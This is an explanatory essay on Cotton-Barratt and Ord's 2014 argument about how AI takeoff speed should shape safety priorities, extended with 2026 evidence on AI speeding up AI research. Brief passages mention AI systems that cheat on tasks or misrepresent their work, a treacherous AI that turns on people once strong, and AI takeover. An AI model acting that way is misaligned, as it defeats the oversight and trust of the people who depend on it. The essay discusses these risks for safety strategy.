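# Cotton-Barratt and Ord on how takeoff speed should shape AI safety priorities

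## What Cotton-Barratt and Ord argued in 2014

*Strategic considerations about different speeds of AI takeoff* (2014) is a short piece by Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, then researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level ability across a wide range of tasks, and "takeoff", the passage from near human-level AI to AI that far exceeds people in almost all areas. Nobody knew how long a takeoff would last, so Cotton-Barratt and Ord asked what people working on AI safety should do in the meantime. They recommended pushing towards a slow takeoff, because it is more likely to go well. They also recommended that early safety research mostly prepare for a fast takeoff, because much less other work will go into that case, so each extra piece will count for more.

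The Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed until it closed in 2024, published the piece on 12 August 2014. A copy on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good, is dated 13 August and labelled as coming from the Global Priorities Project. According to *Special projects at the Centre for Effective Altruism* (2014), this project was a joint initiative of the Institute and the Centre for Effective Altruism to set priorities among the world's pressing problems. Cotton-Barratt was its lead researcher. In *Conversation with Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Global Priorities Project*, Grace (2014) noted that March that the project was new and meant to try different kinds of work before settling on the most valuable. Ord, a philosopher, had earlier co-founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give part of their income to charity.

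Until then, most of the debate about takeoff was over which speed was more likely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who originated much of the thinking about self-improving AI, had argued at length with the economist Robin Hanson about whether a fast takeoff was plausible. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, also from 2014, favored a faster takeoff. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a chapter summary that an online reading group used that October, Bostrom concluded that a takeoff lasting between minutes and years looks likely, though a slower one is possible. The summary's writer did not think the argument held. Cotton-Barratt and Ord asked which speed is more desirable, a question they thought people had discussed less, and what the answer implies. They took no position on which speed was more likely and gave no probability for either.

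### Takeoff speed and AI timelines

Cotton-Barratt and Ord measure takeoff from when AI first comes near human level to when it far exceeds human capacities in almost all areas. They also give an alternative endpoint, when AI systems do almost all economically productive work. A fast takeoff takes months, weeks or days, while a slow one takes years or decades.

Other writers use "fast" and "slow" for different lengths of time. Bostrom keeps "fast" for takeoffs of minutes to days and "slow" for decades or centuries, and calls those of months or years "moderate". A takeoff of three months and one of three years are both moderate by his definition, whereas Cotton-Barratt and Ord would call the first fast and the second slow. Writers also differ on when takeoff starts and ends. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, a later forecasting essay, measures it from AI that could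 readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. That period may start well before any system is near human level overall. It may also end sooner than Cotton-Barratt and Ord's, since AI that could automate every cognitive task need not yet far exceed people or be doing most of the world's work. The same course of events can therefore give a longer or shorter takeoff by this definition than by theirs.

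Takeoff speed is also distinct from AI timelines, which concern how long it will be until AGI, or AI with transformative effects, arrives. AGI might be fifty years away and then far surpass human ability within a week, or it might be two years away and take another twenty to get that far. The two are related, however, when timelines are defined by AI's effects on the world. In his March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord measures the time until AI is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it had the wrong goals. He said in an interview (Wiblin 2026) that this threshold lies "somewhere towards superintelligence", so some of the takeoff comes before it, and a slow takeoff pushes the date back. The 2014 piece is about what happens after AI reaches roughly human level, whenever that may be.

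### The case against doing research early

The piece builds on *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, an essay Ord had finished about six weeks earlier, in July 2014. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of some other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Ord expected work to reduce such risks to go on for decades, and he asked how the value of an hour of that work depends on whether people do it early or late.

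Ord's main reason for waiting is nearsightedness, meaning that the further away a problem is, the harder it is to see its form, its likelihood and the best ways of dealing with it. Ord imagines someone who spends a decade on ways to make self-improving AI safer. She may later find that AI was not the most serious risk, that she worked on the wrong part of it, that mainstream AI researchers would have solved her problem anyway, or that policy work would have done more good. In any of these cases, she has lost some of the value of her decade. Although she could not have known this at the start, she could have waited until she knew more. Other things being equal, then, an hour of work is worth more the later it is done.

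Other things are not equal, and Ord describes several effects that favour early work. One is course setting. If a movement is building up specialists against one particular risk when it ought to be training generalists, the gain from correcting this is greater the sooner someone does it. Self-improvement works in a similar way: a student who takes a degree early has more years in which to use it, and an organisation that becomes more efficient, or less likely to collapse, keeps the benefit for longer. (This is ordinary improvement by people and institutions. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI so that each gain speeds up the next, is a separate idea.)

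Growth can be even more powerful. Money in a bank or the stock market might buy twice as much labour after two or three decades. A movement can grow much faster, since some recruits go on to recruit others, and Ord thought that one early hour spent recruiting could well yield a hundred hours of work later on. But growth levels off once the people who are easiest to interest have joined, and a movement that expands too quickly may change its values or fall apart.

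The last effect is serial depth. Some research may have to be done in sequence because each result depends on the one before, just as builders cannot put up the tenth storey of a skyscraper before the ninth. If so, adding many researchers at the end cannot make up for a late start. Ord was less certain of this effect than of any other in the essay. The business examples Ord knew of involved a couple of years at most, which gives little reason to start decades ahead.

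For AI, Ord used a Future of Humanity Institute survey that asked 174 experts when there would be an even chance of roughly human-level AI. The median answer was 2040, and 2050 among a subgroup of leading AI researchers. Most of the risk therefore seemed to lie 25 to 35 years ahead, far enough for nearsightedness to matter a great deal. Ord thought it "quite plausible" that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while work on growth or on finding a better direction might be worth ten times as much. If both guesses are relative to later research, an hour of recruiting in 2014 was worth more than a hundred hours of technical work. Ord had no model behind these guesses and said that quantitative models might change the conclusions. He still advised spending the next decade mainly on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leaving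 most of the research on particular risks until afterwards.

### Why do any early research at all?

This result was awkward for anyone doing technical AI safety research in 2014, though Ord allowed exceptions. Some early research might show whether the risk was credible and which parts of it deserved attention. It might also give the subject enough academic standing to attract mainstream researchers, and keep supporters who would drift away if the cause stayed abstract for too long. But on this account, the research is valuable mainly for its effect on the movement's direction and size, rather than for solving any part of the safety problem.

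Cotton-Barratt gave a more direct reason, which Ord credited in a note added later to the Institute's copy of the essay. Nobody knows when the risk will arrive, and the amount of work done on it each year is likely to rise. Extra work on a problem is also expected to help less when much other work is being done on it. If the risk arrives early, few people will have worked on it by then, so one more researcher makes more difference than if it arrives late. Some research should therefore happen sooner than nearsightedness alone would suggest, as a hedge against an early arrival. Ord wrote that this "can be a large effect".

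The note concerns timelines. Cotton-Barratt developed the point in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), an explicit reply to Ord's essay, observing that many people will be able to work on late risks but "only we are in a position to mitigate early risks". The August 2014 piece applies the same reasoning to takeoff speed instead of arrival date. A fast takeoff, like an early arrival, reduces the total work people can do before the problem has to be solved.

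The argument about arrival dates answers Ord's worry better than the argument about takeoff speed, because it gives a reason to start early. Suppose AGI arrives in 2045 and takes off within a week. A researcher in 2040 still sees the problem more clearly than one in 2014 did, so nearsightedness still counts against the earlier work. The fast takeoff removes the period after 2045 when researchers could have studied AGI itself. The argument about takeoff speed is therefore mainly advice on what early research should prepare for, assuming someone will do it.

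### The argument step by step

The reasoning of Cotton-Barratt and Ord can be set out in four steps.

1. If takeoff is slow, people will do far more safety work than if it is fast. Researchers will have time to see what kind of system they are dealing with, and wide public concern might raise the total, on the authors' guess, to hundreds of times what went before.
2. This makes a slow takeoff more likely to end well. Anyone with a chance to influence the speed should generally push towards a slow takeoff.
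3. If takeoff is fast, the total amount of safety work will be much smaller, so an extra unit of work is likely to have a larger marginal effect, meaning that it makes more difference given everything others will do. Early safety research should generally aim at fast takeoffs.
4. When choosing direct technical research, it may therefore be reasonable to condition on a fast takeoff, which means planning as if one were certain to happen. When choosing a strategic direction, conditioning on a fast takeoff is a mistake, because the choice may itself change how likely a fast takeoff is.

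Both recommendations rest on the premise that people will do more safety work if takeoff is slow than if it is fast. This makes a slow takeoff preferable, but it also means that a researcher working early has the fewest colleagues to rely on if takeoff is fast. It is consistent to prepare for a fast takeoff while trying to make one less likely, just as fire engineers both prepare for fires and try to prevent them. Cotton-Barratt and Ord describe the research as a hedge against an outcome they do not want.

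Planning as if a fast takeoff were certain is acceptable for one kind of decision and wrong for another. It is acceptable for choosing a research topic, because that choice will hardly affect how fast takeoff is. For example, a researcher might be choosing between a method for checking an AI system before anyone switches it on and a method for correcting a system gradually over years of use. Only the first is much help in a fast takeoff, and many other people will have time to develop the second in a slow one. The researcher therefore loses little by assuming a fast takeoff when picking a topic.

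The main drawback of promoting a design that would let an AI system improve itself quickly is that it might make a fast takeoff more likely. Someone who treats a fast takeoff as certain leaves this drawback out of the decision, because on that assumption nothing can make one more likely. Cotton-Barratt and Ord give the example of brain-like AI, which looks worse than the alternatives to someone who assumes a fast takeoff but may look better otherwise.

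Cotton-Barratt and Ord argued that early safety research should favor preparing for fast takeoffs over slow ones. People could do little during a takeoff that lasts a week, so the work they did beforehand would make up most of the safety work in that scenario. They also preferred that takeoff be slow, but that preference applies to attempts to influence its speed, not to which scenario technical researchers should prepare for.

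Cotton-Barratt and Ord make these claims with some caution. They use the word "generally" in both recommendations, say that conditioning on a fast takeoff "may be reasonable", and allow that a better understanding of the scenarios could strengthen or outweigh either recommendation. They do not say how unlikely a fast takeoff would have to be before research on slow ones became the better choice.

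### The field in 2014

Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought that people working on AGI safety had already taken in the second recommendation and "sensibly focused" on fast takeoffs. They were less sure that the community had given proper weight to the first, which was to push towards a slow takeoff, and they wrote "we" to include themselves among those who might have neglected it. They offered no survey of research projects to support these judgements, so these are the impressions of two people who knew a small field well.

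Their example was safety researchers' attention to recursive self-improvement. Cotton-Barratt and Ord approved of this research because it highlighted the dangers of a fast takeoff and hedged against one. But they worried that warnings about how powerful self-improving systems could be might encourage people who were thinking of building AGI to design such a system, and so bring about the faster takeoff that the warnings were meant to prevent.

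## Why a slower takeoff is thought safer, and whether to push for one

Cotton-Barratt and Ord gave three reasons to expect a better outcome from a slow takeoff. One is that nearsightedness would matter less. If AI stays near human level for some years, safety researchers can study those systems directly and choose their work accordingly. Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought this could make the work "several times more valuable".

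They thought the spread of concern through society might matter even more. The danger would look imminent, and they could easily imagine public support for addressing it matching or exceeding support for work on climate change. That might raise the total work on securing a good outcome to perhaps "hundreds of times" everything done before. Much of this work would have to be done in parallel, but they expected the quantity to outweigh that drawback. A longer takeoff also leaves more time for work done in sequence.

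Both figures are guesses, not results from a model. If both are right, the later work would be three times as useful and two hundred times as plentiful, making it worth six hundred times the earlier total. The chance of success would not rise in proportion, since extra work helps less as the total grows, but the advantage would still be large even if the guesses were far too high.

Finally, a slow takeoff is thought safer because it seems more likely to lead to a multipolar outcome, in which many actors or AI systems hold power instead of one. A company that develops AGI commercially would probably license copies for many uses, and competitors would have time to catch up. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that openly released models trail the best closed ones by four months. That lag hardly matters in a ten-year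 takeoff, but it is longer than an entire takeoff of a few weeks.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord did not think multipolar outcomes were clearly good overall. In the short term, a multipolar outcome would probably stay closer to the existing balance of power, which gives people more time to work on safety. It would also depend less on any single system, so if one AI behaves well only until it is strong enough to turn on people, the damage may be smaller.

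### The example of brain-like AI

Planning only for a fast takeoff can lead to the wrong choice when a decision affects how likely a slow takeoff is. Cotton-Barratt and Ord illustrated this with neuromorphic AI, which imitates the brain. A brain-like AGI would be much harder to understand and control than one with a clear internal structure, and people concerned with safety had opposed the approach for that reason. But the same opacity might make it harder for the system to improve itself quickly, which would make a fast takeoff less likely. Cotton-Barratt and Ord concluded that "we should perhaps prefer neuromorphic approaches".

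They attached no numbers to the example. The ones below are invented to show how the reasoning works.

| Design | Chance of fast takeoff | Chance of success if fast | Chance of success if slow | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.50 |
| Brain-like | 30% | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.55 |

The overall chance is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.50 for the ordinary design and 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.55 for the brain-like design. Someone who assumes a fast takeoff compares only 0.3 with 0.2 and rejects the brain-like design, although it is the better choice overall.

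The result is sensitive to the inputs. With these chances of success, the brain-like design is better only if it brings the chance of a fast takeoff below 40%. The table also assumes that the extra years of a slow takeoff fully make up for the design's opacity. If they don't, and the chance of success in a slow takeoff falls from 0.7 to 0.6, the overall chance for the brain-like design drops to 0.48 and the ordinary design is better. The example therefore does not settle whether to favour brain-like AI, but it does show that the question cannot be answered by looking at fast takeoffs alone.

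The AI systems companies have built since 2014 cast some doubt on the example. Large neural networks are opaque in much the way that worried Cotton-Barratt and Ord, though they are not copies of the brain. Yet they have sped up AI research by writing code and running experiments, as human researchers do, and they can help build a better successor without understanding their own inner workings.

Someone who assumes takeoff will be fast would also overlook the worry that publicising recursive self-improvement might encourage it. Chan and colleagues note that leading AI companies now aim to automate AI research, but the competitive advantage would be reason enough to do so even without warnings from safety researchers.

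### How people could waste a slow takeoff

More time helps only if people use it, and gradual progress may make them less inclined to. Each more capable system that causes no catastrophe is some evidence that the worriers were wrong. After several years, anyone who still warns of disaster may look alarmist, even if AI becomes dangerous only at a level of ability it has not yet reached. Concern might then shrink during a slow takeoff, although Cotton-Barratt and Ord expected it to grow.

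Society may also come to depend on AI too heavily to stop using it. Governments have restricted dangerous technologies before, but mostly when the harm was obvious or when they lost little by giving the technology up. DDT was visibly killing off birds of prey, and chemical weapons are of limited use against a prepared army. The major nuclear powers, by contrast, have never cut their arsenals below what they need for a credible deterrent. Advanced AI would be very hard to give up once businesses and armed forces had organised themselves around it.

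Another problem is that a slow takeoff may have no obvious moment at which to stop and check for danger. Before the first nuclear test, physicists worked out whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and before CERN started its new particle collider, physicists examined whether it could cause a disaster. Those projects had a clear threshold to cross, but in a long series of small improvements, developers may take each step without much thought because it differs so little from the last. Small risks still add up, so a hundred steps that each carry a 0.5% chance of catastrophe together carry about a 39% chance.

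In a slow takeoff, outsiders have a better chance of noticing a dangerous project and restraining it, but how much this helps depends on how competent the institutions responsible for restraining it are. Their record is mixed. Regulation greatly reduced acid rain, and biologists at the 1975 Asilomar conference agreed to limits on their own research into recombinant DNA. The response to climate change has been much weaker, and the response to Covid-19 was not encouraging either.

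These objections are reasons to expect less benefit from a slow takeoff, but not reasons to think a fast one is safer. A fast takeoff gives institutions no time to respond, well or badly, and a few huge steps are harder to check than many small ones. One can therefore accept all four objections and still reasonably think a slow takeoff is safer on the whole. But they are a reason not to assume that the extra safety work will happen by itself.

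### Has safety work grown as expected?

AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) puts spending on AI safety in 2014 at $1.75 million, almost all of it at the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. Spending reached $3.3 million in 2015 and about $6.6 million in 2016. By 2024, philanthropists were giving $110 million to $130 million a year, according to the online reference site Longterm Wiki. That is 63 to 74 times the 2014 total, before adjusting for inflation, and it excludes safety spending by governments and AI companies.

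Staff numbers have probably grown by a similar factor. Longterm Wiki gives the equivalent of 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, with 600 in technical research and 500 in other work such as policy. If a worker in 2014 cost $100,000 a year, that year's budget would have paid for about seventeen people, so the field would have grown roughly 65-fold. Longterm Wiki's count covers only organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations. *Safety Research & Resources*, a similar site, cites an estimate by the careers charity 80,000 Hours of "several thousand people", including researchers at major AI companies and universities. On that count the increase since 2014 might be well over a hundredfold, though part of it would come from counting more kinds of people.

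These figures show growth from one year to another, whereas Cotton-Barratt and Ord compared the total work during a slow takeoff with the total done before it, which is a much higher bar. If spending grew steadily between 2017 and 2024, philanthropists spent roughly $400 million on AI safety from 2014 to 2024. A hundred times that is $40 billion, or more than 300 years of giving at the 2024 rate. Safety work has therefore grown a great deal, but it has not come close to "hundreds of times" the earlier total. Its funding is also far smaller than that for climate change, on which governments and companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

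Concern has spread much further than you would guess from the budgets. In 2014 Cotton-Barratt and Ord were writing for a community centred on two small institutes. Chan and colleagues call for urgent government action on AI that automates AI research. They include the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

Work on making AI more capable has also grown, and probably faster. *Safety Research & Resources* gives growth rates of 21% a year for technical safety staff and 30% for governance and policy staff, and says the gap between safety and capabilities work is widening. At 25% a year, the number of safety workers doubles about every three years. Chan and colleagues observe that leading AI companies are investing capital equal to a larger share of US GDP than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined.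 No one has measured both kinds of work on the same scale, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The gap matters for the argument because extra safety work helps less if AI systems become more powerful faster than researchers learn to control them.

### How fast AI is speeding up its own development

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, according to Campbell (2026) in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Chan and colleagues put the share at 1% in March and describe this as work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision. Anthropic relied on ratings by its own models, so the exact percentage deserves some caution, but a rise of that size in five months is hard to explain by rating errors alone.

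Progress need not be faster just because AI leads more of the work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied this at Anthropic for eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate from benchmark scores was 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

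The doubling is less certain than it sounds. The estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. METR also disclosed, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports preliminary evidence, from two case studies in July 2026, that AI agents could not yet carry out open-ended research by themselves.

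Whether a modest acceleration turns into a fast takeoff depends largely on what Chan and colleagues call the returns to research effort, or r. Better AI adds to the research workforce, but further improvements also become harder to find. Progress keeps accelerating if r is above 1, because the growing workforce more than offsets the growing difficulty, and fades if r is below 1. They cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from past AI research. If r stayed at that level after full automation, and nothing else got in the way, progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half.

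Other factors may well hinder such an explosion. Researchers need computing power for experiments, and the evidence is mixed on whether this need will hold them back. A single training run can also take three months or more. Chan and colleagues judged in September 2026 that AI had not yet raised productivity enough to set off an explosion of this kind, though it was likely getting close. After METR's assessment, Cotra (2026) calculated in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

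A takeoff that lasts only a few days from the first system near human level now looks unlikely. AI systems already complete research tasks that take experts hours or days, and researchers have had time to study them. But AI could still improve gradually for several years and then extremely rapidly for some months. Researchers would then get to do much of the better-informed work that Cotton-Barratt and Ord hoped for, but society might still have too little time for the enormous increase in effort.

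### AI systems as safety researchers

Cotton-Barratt and Ord assumed that a fast takeoff leaves little time for safety work. That is true if people do the work, but AI systems could do a great deal in a few months. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at running costs like today's, one leading company would have enough computing power for a workforce equivalent to at least millions of them. If the figure were one million and the company assigned a fifth of them to safety, it would have the equivalent of 200,000 safety researchers, about 180 times the 1,100 people working on safety in 2025. In an October 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Ajeya Cotra of METR argued for planning such a shift of AI labour.

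If this worked, a fast takeoff would be less dangerous, and a slow one would have less of an advantage. Some early evidence supports it, since AI systems have already found better solutions than human experts to one AI safety research problem. But some protective measures can't be carried out as fast as software runs. For example, AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people still have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one person at a time.

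The larger difficulty is that if an AI system does the research on whether it will behave as intended, safety researchers have to trust it before they have the answer. An untrustworthy system might pass its flaws on to its successors, and people who take less part in the work may lose the expertise to notice. As Chan and colleagues note, today's systems already sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent what they have done, and recent generations have become harder to oversee. People can check some results directly, such as whether a new method catches more errors on a known test. For research that they cannot easily check, a slower takeoff still gives them longer to find out which systems to rely on.

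### Whether to slow AI down

The gain from pushing for a slow takeoff depends on how much more likely success is in a slow takeoff than in a fast one. For the ordinary design in the table, the chance of success is 40 percentage points higher in a slow takeoff, so shifting ten percentage points of probability from a fast takeoff to a slow one raises the overall chance of success by four points. Someone who thinks the two are equally safe, or that no takeoff is coming, would expect no gain from pushing.

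This may explain much of the disagreement over AI policy. In a post online by February 2026 on her blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra wrote that even people who doubt that AI threatens humanity's survival now often expect AGI within ten years. She suspects that many of them also expect AGI to take a very long time to transform the physical world. She therefore suggests measuring takeoff by progress in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. For example, if AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists in these fields in 2028, the measure would be how many years of progress, at the old human rate, each calendar year then brings.

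On a fast-takeoff view, AI first improves its own software for some months, while physical technology changes little. The resulting superintelligence then produces centuries' worth of inventions within months, weeks or even days. On a slow-takeoff view, AI cannot improve that quickly until machines have also automated the physical work of making chips and everything else AI runs on, so the change takes years. Cotra thinks most sceptics expect neither, and instead expect automated science to speed up research modestly or merely keep it from slowing down.

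These expectations lead to very different policies. If a six-month lead in AI becomes a lead of centuries in weapons technology, the first country to build AGI could impose its will on all the others. A delay of a year or two could be extremely valuable in that case, because people could adjust to the technology of 2100 before facing that of 2200. If AI only adds half a percentage point to economic growth, the same delay costs money and brings little benefit.

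Some AI companies accept the case for slowing down, at least in principle. OpenAI has said it prefers a slow takeoff. In *When AI builds itself*, its June 2026 report on AI's growing part in AI development, Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause work on the most advanced systems. This would let society and alignment research keep up, according to the passage The Decoder quotes.

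A company that slows down alone may fall behind its rivals, so Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare ways of verifying agreements between companies or countries. They also propose considering limits on how far capabilities may rise within a given period, and plans for halting particular AI research work in data centres. Using such powers would delay medical cures as well as the dangers, and a government could abuse them by holding back every company except one it favours. Governments would need to have these powers ready before an intelligence explosion began, because they would take time to set up and the explosion would move faster than ordinary policymaking.

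## Why early safety research should aim at fast takeoffs

Attempts to slow AI down may fail, so safety researchers have to decide which kind of takeoff to prepare for. Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommended preparing for a fast one because people will do less safety work in that case, so extra work makes more difference. They did not calculate how much more. The recommendation holds only if the value of extra work falls steeply enough, as the total grows, to outweigh the lower probability of a fast takeoff.

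### Problems of unknown difficulty

In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), Cotton-Barratt considers problems that need solving only once and whose difficulty people cannot estimate even to the nearest factor of ten. Examples are building an economical fusion reactor and writing down a concrete description of human values. In the model, each problem has a threshold of D units of work. Reaching the threshold solves the problem completely, and anything less achieves nothing.

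Nobody knows D, so Cotton-Barratt assumes that it is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale between a lowest plausible value, x, and a highest, y. This means that D is as likely to lie between 10 and 100 units as between 100 and 1,000. The chance of solving the problem with z units of work is then

ln(z/x) / ln(y/x).

Each doubling of z adds the same amount to this chance, a pattern known as logarithmic returns. One extra unit of work adds about

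1 / (z × ln(y/x)).

The logarithm in this expression stays the same however much work people do, so the value of an extra unit is proportional to 1 divided by the total. A unit added to 100 others does a hundred times as much good as a unit added to 10,000.

The assumption is meant for problems whose difficulty we really don't know. Cotton-Barratt's rough test is that no range from X to 10X should have more than a 30% chance of containing D. Vaccinating the world against a new virus would fail this test, because it would clearly cost billions of dollars, and two million is no more use than one million.

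AI safety is also a field with many problems rather than a single one. Cotton-Barratt argued in a follow-up post that such fields tend to show logarithmic returns too, if their problems vary widely in difficulty and the difficulty of a problem has little to do with the benefit of solving it. The fit is only approximate. In one spreadsheet example, researchers worked in parallel on 100 problems, each 5% harder than the last. Doubling the total work from 1,000 to 2,000 units reduced the value of extra work by a factor of 1.4, whereas logarithmic returns would have halved it. Cotton-Barratt also warned that the approximation can fail when a field is new, as AI safety was in 2014.

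### A worked case

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a fast takeoff has a 20% chance and that people would do 100 units of safety work in total before it ended. A slow takeoff has an 80% chance, and people would do 10,000 units, or 100 times as much, which is a more cautious figure than Cotton-Barratt and Ord's "hundreds of times". Solving the problem could take anywhere from 1 to 1,000,000 units of work.

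| Takeoff | Probability | Total work | Chance of success | Added by one extra unit | Added, times probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 20% | 100 | 33% | 0.072 points | 0.0145 points |
| Slow | 80% | 10,000 | 67% | 0.00072 points | 0.00058 points |

The figure in the last column is 25 times higher for work aimed at the fast takeoff. The range of difficulty cancels out, which leaves (0.2/0.8) × (10,000/100) = 25. With these totals, research on slow takeoffs is the better choice only if the chance of a fast takeoff is below about 1%.

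The figure of 25 assumes that early work is equally relevant in both cases. If research on fast takeoffs were half as relevant, the advantage would be 12.5. Nearsightedness probably increases the advantage, since anyone preparing for a slow takeoff has to anticipate AI systems that may appear decades after the first one near human level. The total amount of safety research in each case matters just as much as relevance. If AI systems did enough safety research during a fast takeoff to bring the total to 1,000 units, the advantage would fall to 2.5.

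### The 2015 models of AI arriving soon or later

Cotton-Barratt never published these sums for takeoff speed in the 2014 piece, but did publish similar ones for arrival dates a year later. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt compares work on two problems. S is the problem of making AI safe if roughly human-level AI arrives soon, within 20 years. L is the same problem if it arrives later, 20 to 70 years away. The value of an extra unit of work on S, relative to one on L, is

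v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S).

Here p is the probability of facing the problem, n is how relevant today's work will prove, given nearsightedness, and r is the total work people will do on the problem before they need a solution. The last ratio is inverted because extra work is worth less when the total is larger. Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute estimated each ratio, including h(L)/h(S), which Cotton-Barratt needed for a second model.

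| Ratio | What it compares | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| p(S)/p(L) | Probability of AI soon and AI later | Eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| n(S)/n(L) | Relevance of present work | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| r(L)/r(S) | Total work, past and future | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| h(L)/h(S) | Work done up to 2015 | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

Multiplying the medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so extra work on AI arriving soon was worth about three times as much as work on AI arriving later, even though the researchers thought a later arrival was four or five times as likely.

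This first model assumes that work done now has no effect on how much work others do afterwards. Cotton-Barratt thought that was wrong, and built the second model on the opposite extreme. Here, the work on each problem grows exponentially and feeds on itself, so anyone who raises the total done so far by 1% also raises every later total by 1%. With logarithmic returns, a 1% increase adds the same amount to the chance of success whether people need the solution in ten years or fifty. A late arrival therefore no longer dilutes early work. What matters is how large a share of the existing work one new unit represents, which depends on h:

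v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S) = 0.22 × 3 = 0.66.

On this model, work on AI arriving later was worth about one and a half times as much as work on AI arriving early. Cotton-Barratt had deliberately made the two models err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. The results suggested that neither kind of work was better by several orders of magnitude, and they "weakly" supported giving more attention to an early arrival. They also suggested that anyone preparing for a late arrival should mainly try to attract more people and money to the problem.

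Five to eight guesses per ratio is very little evidence, and only the eight probability estimates followed a discussion. In the first model, the lowest figures multiply to 0.12 and the highest to 153. Perhaps nobody held either combination, but Cotton-Barratt noted that swapping one person's estimates for another's might reverse the conclusion. A different rate of diminishing returns might also reverse it. For example, if success rose with the square root of total work, a tenfold difference in the total would count as a factor of only 3.2, and the first model's result would fall from 3.3 to about 1.

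Cotton-Barratt also pointed out that when the total, r, is uncertain, we should use the average of 1/r, not 1 divided by the average of r. Suppose society has a 10% chance of wasting the slow takeoff in the worked case, so that people do only 100 units of work instead of 10,000. The average total is still above 9,000 units, but an extra unit is worth as much as if the total were only about 920. The advantage of research on fast takeoffs then drops from a factor of 25 to 2.3. Much of the value of preparing for a slow takeoff may therefore come from the possibility that few other people will do so.

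Cotton-Barratt suspected that people would by default neglect the possibility of AI arriving early. If AI has a 1% chance of arriving soon, someone who spends twenty years preparing for that will probably appear to have wasted their time. Researchers who prepare for a fast takeoff will look the same way if the takeoff is slow. In the forum discussion *Report—Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt suggested some work that might suit an early arrival: studying the designs most likely to produce AI, working out ways to contain it, and collecting good data on human values. This work might all turn out to be useless, but could still be worth trying.

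### The estimate of 0.22 in 2026

The 2015 report's "soon" period ends in 2035, and a ratio of 0.22 puts 18% of the probability before that date and the rest between 2035 and 2085. Forecasters in 2026 disagree about whether that is still reasonable. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050. This implies a ratio of roughly 0.2 to 0.3, close to the one from 2015. But the survey sets a high bar for AGI, which has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that is not mainly physical, at no more than five times the cost.

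Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expect AGI much sooner. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, in February 2026 they gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033. These forecasts make the ratio greater than 1. With the other medians unchanged, the first model would then favour an early arrival by a factor of more than 15 and the second by more than 3. 80,000 Hours criticises the definition of AGI used in these forecasts because it requires skill in robotics but not the ability to carry out long projects.

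There is some reason to lean towards the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of forecasts and found that both superforecasters and AI experts had expected slower progress than occurred. Assuming that companies move as fast as they technically can, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave median dates between November 2027 and January 2030 for AI so good at coding that a leading company would rather do without its human software engineers than without the AI. This is a lower bar than AGI. The title of their group's November update, cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), puts the intelligence explosion in 2027.

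The second model favours an early arrival once the ratio passes one third, meaning that more than 25% of the probability falls before 2035. The expert panel's forecasts are close to that threshold, and Metaculus forecasts are well above it. The disagreement between the two models therefore matters less now, at least for anyone who accepts the other estimates from 2015.

### Whether a fast takeoff is too unlikely to plan for

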